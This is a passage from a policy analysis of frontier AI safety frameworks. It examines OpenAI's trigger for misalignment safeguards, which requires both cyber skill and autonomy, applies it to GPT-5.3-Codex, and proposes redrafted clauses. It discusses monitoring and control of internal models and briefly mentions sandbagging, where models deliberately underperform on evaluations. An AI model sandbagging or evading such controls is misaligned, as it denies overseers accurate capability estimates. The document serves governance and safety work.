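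Most unprotected models would presumably do nothing terrible, so the cost of a miss is an expected loss. If a missed model had one chance in a thousand of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $200 million. If one model in ten is autonomous, C alone would be the better trigger only if needless safeguards cost less than about $10 million per model. Extra monitoring for a frontier model could well cost more than that, but a written report on why the model is safe would cost much less. These figures are invented, but they show why C alone may be a good trigger for a report and a poor one for the most expensive protections.

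A company could settle part of this in advance by stating how much risk it accepts, as other industries do. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. They recommend that AI companies define such limits and use them to help set capability thresholds. But because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, they recommend that companies base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

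OpenAI has not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, pointed this out and gave the company 16% for setting a risk tolerance, with partial credit for the definition.

If a company stated how much risk it accepts, it could work out how good the autonomy test has to be. Suppose again that an unprotected model with both abilities has one chance in 1,000 of causing severe harm, that safeguards remove the risk, and that the company accepts two chances in 10,000. Triggering on C alone leaves one chance in 10,000, which is within the limit, but triggering on C AND A leaves 4.6. To meet the limit, the combined trigger would have to catch 80% of models with both abilities, so the autonomy test would have to catch about 89%. Nobody can estimate these risks this precisely,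 but even a rough calculation would show that a test with 60% detection is not good enough to exempt models from safeguards.

### When nobody knows about one half

A test can also be inconclusive, so each condition can be true, false or unknown. C AND A is true if both parts are true, and false if either part is false. Otherwise it is unknown, and the developer needs a default rule to decide what happens next.

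| Cyber skill | Autonomy | Unknown counts as present | Unknown counts as absent | OpenAI's approach in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Shown | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Shown | Unknown | Safeguards | None | None |
| Unknown | Shown | Safeguards | None | Safeguards |
| Unknown | Unknown | Safeguards | None | None |
| Either one ruled out | Any | None | None | None |

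GPT-5.3-Codex was in the fourth row. OpenAI could not rule out a High cyber rating and had no evidence yet of enough autonomy, so the burden of proof was on anyone claiming the model was safe in cyber or dangerous in autonomy. The model would have needed misalignment safeguards if OpenAI had applied the cyber standard to both capabilities, and would not have been rated High if it had applied the autonomy standard to both.

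In the same system card, OpenAI stated a more confident conclusion about AI self-improvement, reporting that its tests indicated it "can rule out High", but it made no such claim about autonomy.

The lenient standard is also inconsistent with OpenAI's precautionary ratings in biology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such ratings as an example of a safety margin. For sandbagging, another Research Category, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. OpenAI could have used the same approach for autonomy.

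When OpenAI doesn't know whether a model is autonomous, counting autonomy as present is better than counting it as absent, because a developer that wants the exemption then has to build a good test. The drawback is that without a robust test, OpenAI can hardly rule out autonomy for any capable agent, so nearly every High cyber model would need the safeguards and the second condition would exempt almost none. That is a reasonable defence of treating the two halves differently. But counting unknown autonomy as absent has a worse result, since the safeguards aren't triggered until somebody builds a good test, and the developer has little reason to hurry.

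Caution becomes excessive if a drafter applies it separately to each of a long list of conditions. Suppose a harm requires four abilities, and the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having each. The developer can't rule out any one of them, but if they are independent, the chance that the model has all four is one in 10,000. It is better to ask whether the developer can rule out the whole combination. For C and A, it often won't be able to. If the chances of C and A are 50% and 30%, the chance of both is at least 15%, provided that models skilled at hacking are no less likely than other models to be autonomous.

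### The later of two dates

A trigger that requires both cyber skill and autonomy (C AND A) fires when the second of the two arrives. If models become autonomous first, it fires on the same day as a trigger based on C alone. If cyber skill comes first, it fires later than C alone would, and the developer can use the extra time to build safeguards or go without them.

Suppose OpenAI set the autonomy threshold at 40 hours on METR's 50% time horizon. The first model to reach High in cyber has a horizon of 5 hours, so the horizon would have to double three times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. Reaching the threshold would take about 9 months at the faster pace and 12 at the slower one.

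OpenAI's record gives a rough idea of how long safeguards take. OpenAI began monitoring its internal models around September 2025, and about ten months later, its July 2026 disclosure described a monitor that could pause a task. The company may have been able to work faster, and that monitor covered one model in limited use, but ten months is a plausible figure for the example.

| Event | Months after the High cyber rating, 89-day doubling | Months after the rating, four-month doubling |
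|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a 40-hour horizon | 9 | 12 |
| Safeguards ready if work starts at the cyber rating | 10 | 10 |
| Safeguards ready if work starts when both conditions hold | 19 | 22 |

If work starts at the cyber rating, the safeguards arrive a month late or two months early. If it starts only when the combined trigger fires, the company has to restrict its best model for ten months or use it without the safeguards. Karnofsky (2024) describes commitments that include a promise to delay deployment if necessary. A late trigger makes the necessary delay longer, and a company is more likely to break its promise if the delay is ten months than if it is a few weeks.

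OpenAI promises to start work early when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Long-range autonomy has no threshold, so it isn't clear that the promise covers it. The framework's rule for Critical models is stronger, and OpenAI applies it to models "forecasted to reach" that tier as well as those that have reached it.

The first cyber model that OpenAI designated Critical came seven months after its first High one. In the example, the combined trigger takes two months longer than that, even at the faster pace. A developer could therefore pass through the whole High tier before meeting the condition for its misalignment safeguards.

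### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to put the condition in the line that requires the safeguard. OpenAI could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column in April 2025. This would have taken almost no work, and critics could have objected to the policy itself long before a launch depended on it. However, developers would still need a way to determine whether a model is autonomous.

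The developer needs a measure for that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that thresholds should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same decision about a model. A developer could check this before publishing a clause by giving three evaluators the test results for an existing model and asking each whether the clause applies. "Long-range autonomy" would probably fail this check because OpenAI's definition gives the evaluators no score to compare.

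A time horizon would work better, but a 40-hour threshold would require new, expensive tasks that are longer than METR's and include defenders and deception.

A measure also allows an early-warning level, at which the developer has to start building safeguards. If the threshold is *H*, the safeguards take *L* months to build and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the warning level is:

*W* = *H* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

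With a 40-hour threshold and ten months of work, the warning level is about 7 hours at the slower pace and just under 4 at the faster one. At the faster pace, the 5-hour model in the example has already passed it. The horizon also jumps when a new model is released. At an 89-day doubling time, it would grow by about 80% in the eleven weeks between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. A cautious developer would therefore set the level lower still and accept some wasted work if progress slows down.

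Treating an unknown capability as present closes the gap exposed by GPT-5.3-Codex, but until a good test exists, developers may have to apply safeguards they don't need. One way to reduce that burden is to attach one set of consequences to C and another to C AND A. Koessler and colleagues describe similar tiers in other industries. In UK nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues also suggest lighter responses for AI companies, such as telling the board or running deeper tests. A High cyber rating could require a written misalignment case and a proper autonomy test, while the most expensive monitoring could wait until the developer failed to rule out autonomy.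 The drafter would then have to write two standards, and critics could dispute both.

No drafter will foresee every case, so a framework also needs a rule for its own ambiguities. The safest rule is to apply the stricter reading until the developer amends the text. The developer then gains nothing by discovering an ambiguity on launch day. The developer should apply the rule to each model separately, because the stricter reading for a model skilled in hacking may not be the stricter one for a model skilled in biology. A carelessly worded sentence could still impose a burdensome duty that nobody intended, though a quick amendment procedure would limit the damage.

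Such a procedure is only fair if the public sees changes before they take effect. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days of making them, so it could remove a safeguard and launch a model before anyone outside knew. It would be better if the company had to publish a weaker rule 30 days before relying on it but could apply a stronger rule at once. For safeguards on internal use, the notice has to come before that use begins, not just before public release. The drawback is that the company would have to wait a month even when the old rule was wrong.

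Finally, an independent reviewer could settle disputes about what a clause means. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and the framework makes outside expert opinions optional. An outsider would have had less reason to choose the reading that favored a launch. The reviewer would need access to confidential test results, would have to decide quickly, and might come to depend on the company for future work. The reviewer should only interpret the clause, not decide how much risk the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for that decision.

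A developer could also avoid the problem by using a trigger that doesn't depend on capabilities, as OpenAI has done by monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools. Such triggers cover many harmless models, so they suit basic protections better than the most restrictive ones.

### The cyber clause, rewritten

A company could adopt most of these repairs whichever policy it preferred. If it wanted a High cyber rating to be enough, the clause could read:

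> Before large-scale internal use of a model that we treat as High in cybersecurity, we will complete a Safeguards Report on misalignment, and the Safety Advisory Group must find that the model meets our High standard. This applies whatever the model's level of autonomy. The report may cite a lack of long-range autonomy only if a test named in this framework supports that claim.

If the company wanted to require both capabilities, it could write:

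> If we treat a model as High in cybersecurity and cannot rule out long-range autonomy, we will have misalignment safeguards that meet our High standard in place before large-scale internal use. We can rule out long-range autonomy only if the upper estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, on attack scenarios with active defences, is below 40 hours. If we have no valid result, we will treat the model as autonomous. We will start building these safeguards when any of our models reaches 4 hours.

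Either version would need the same supporting rules:

> We treat a model as High unless we can rule out that it is. Internal use includes training and testing. Internal use is large-scale if more than 100 copies can use tools at once, or if any copy can change the systems that contain or monitor our models. If a rule has more than one reasonable meaning, we will follow the one that requires more protection for the model in question until we amend the rule. An amendment that weakens a safeguard takes effect 30 days after we publish it. An outside reviewer appointed by our board will settle disputes about meaning within ten working days and publish the reasons.

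These numbers are examples, and a company would have to justify its own. The allowance of 100 copies leaves room for the first tests a company must run before it can rate a new model.

Both versions of the condition would have required OpenAI to act on GPT-5.3-Codex before using it widely. The cyber rating alone would have met the single condition. The model would also have met the double condition, because OpenAI had no valid autonomy result and so would have had to treat it as autonomous.

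The two clauses differ once a good test exists. If GPT-5.3-Codex had scored well below 40 hours, the first clause would still have required a report, though probably a short one, while the second would have required nothing. The second clause therefore makes the requirement to explain in writing why a model is safe depend on a single test. That is unwise if the test misses four autonomous models in ten, but reasonable if it detects around 90% of them and also catches models that deliberately underperform.
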